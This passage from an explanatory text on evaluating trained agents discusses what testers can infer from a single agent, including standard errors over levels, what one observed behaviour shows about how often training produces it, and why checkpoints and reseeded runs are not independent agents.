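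### When only one agent exists

Testers often have only one agent, because training another would cost too much or the training code is not available. They can still learn a lot about that agent. If it takes the gem in 70 per cent of 1,000 levels with one background and 50 per cent of 1,000 levels with another, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the background clearly affects this agent's choices.

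One agent that shows the behaviour also proves that the training method can produce it, but gives little evidence of how often. The tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 5 per cent of agents trained this way would show it. If the rate were lower, the chance of seeing the behaviour in the first agent would be less than 5 per cent. Even this conclusion requires that the tester chose the behaviour before seeing the agent, because an agent tested in a hundred ways will probably be unusual in some of them.

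Checkpoints from one training run are not separate agents, because they share their initial weights and most of their training history. Retraining only the last stage with new seeds takes less compute than repeating the full run and shows how much that stage contributes to the variation, but every copy inherits the same earlier training. Training many small agents on a simplified version of the task can show whether the preference depends on the seed, although the larger system may vary by a different amount.

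Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a claim about one trained model may not hold after retraining with a different seed. A developer who retrains the model should therefore repeat the tests, even if the training procedure is unchanged.
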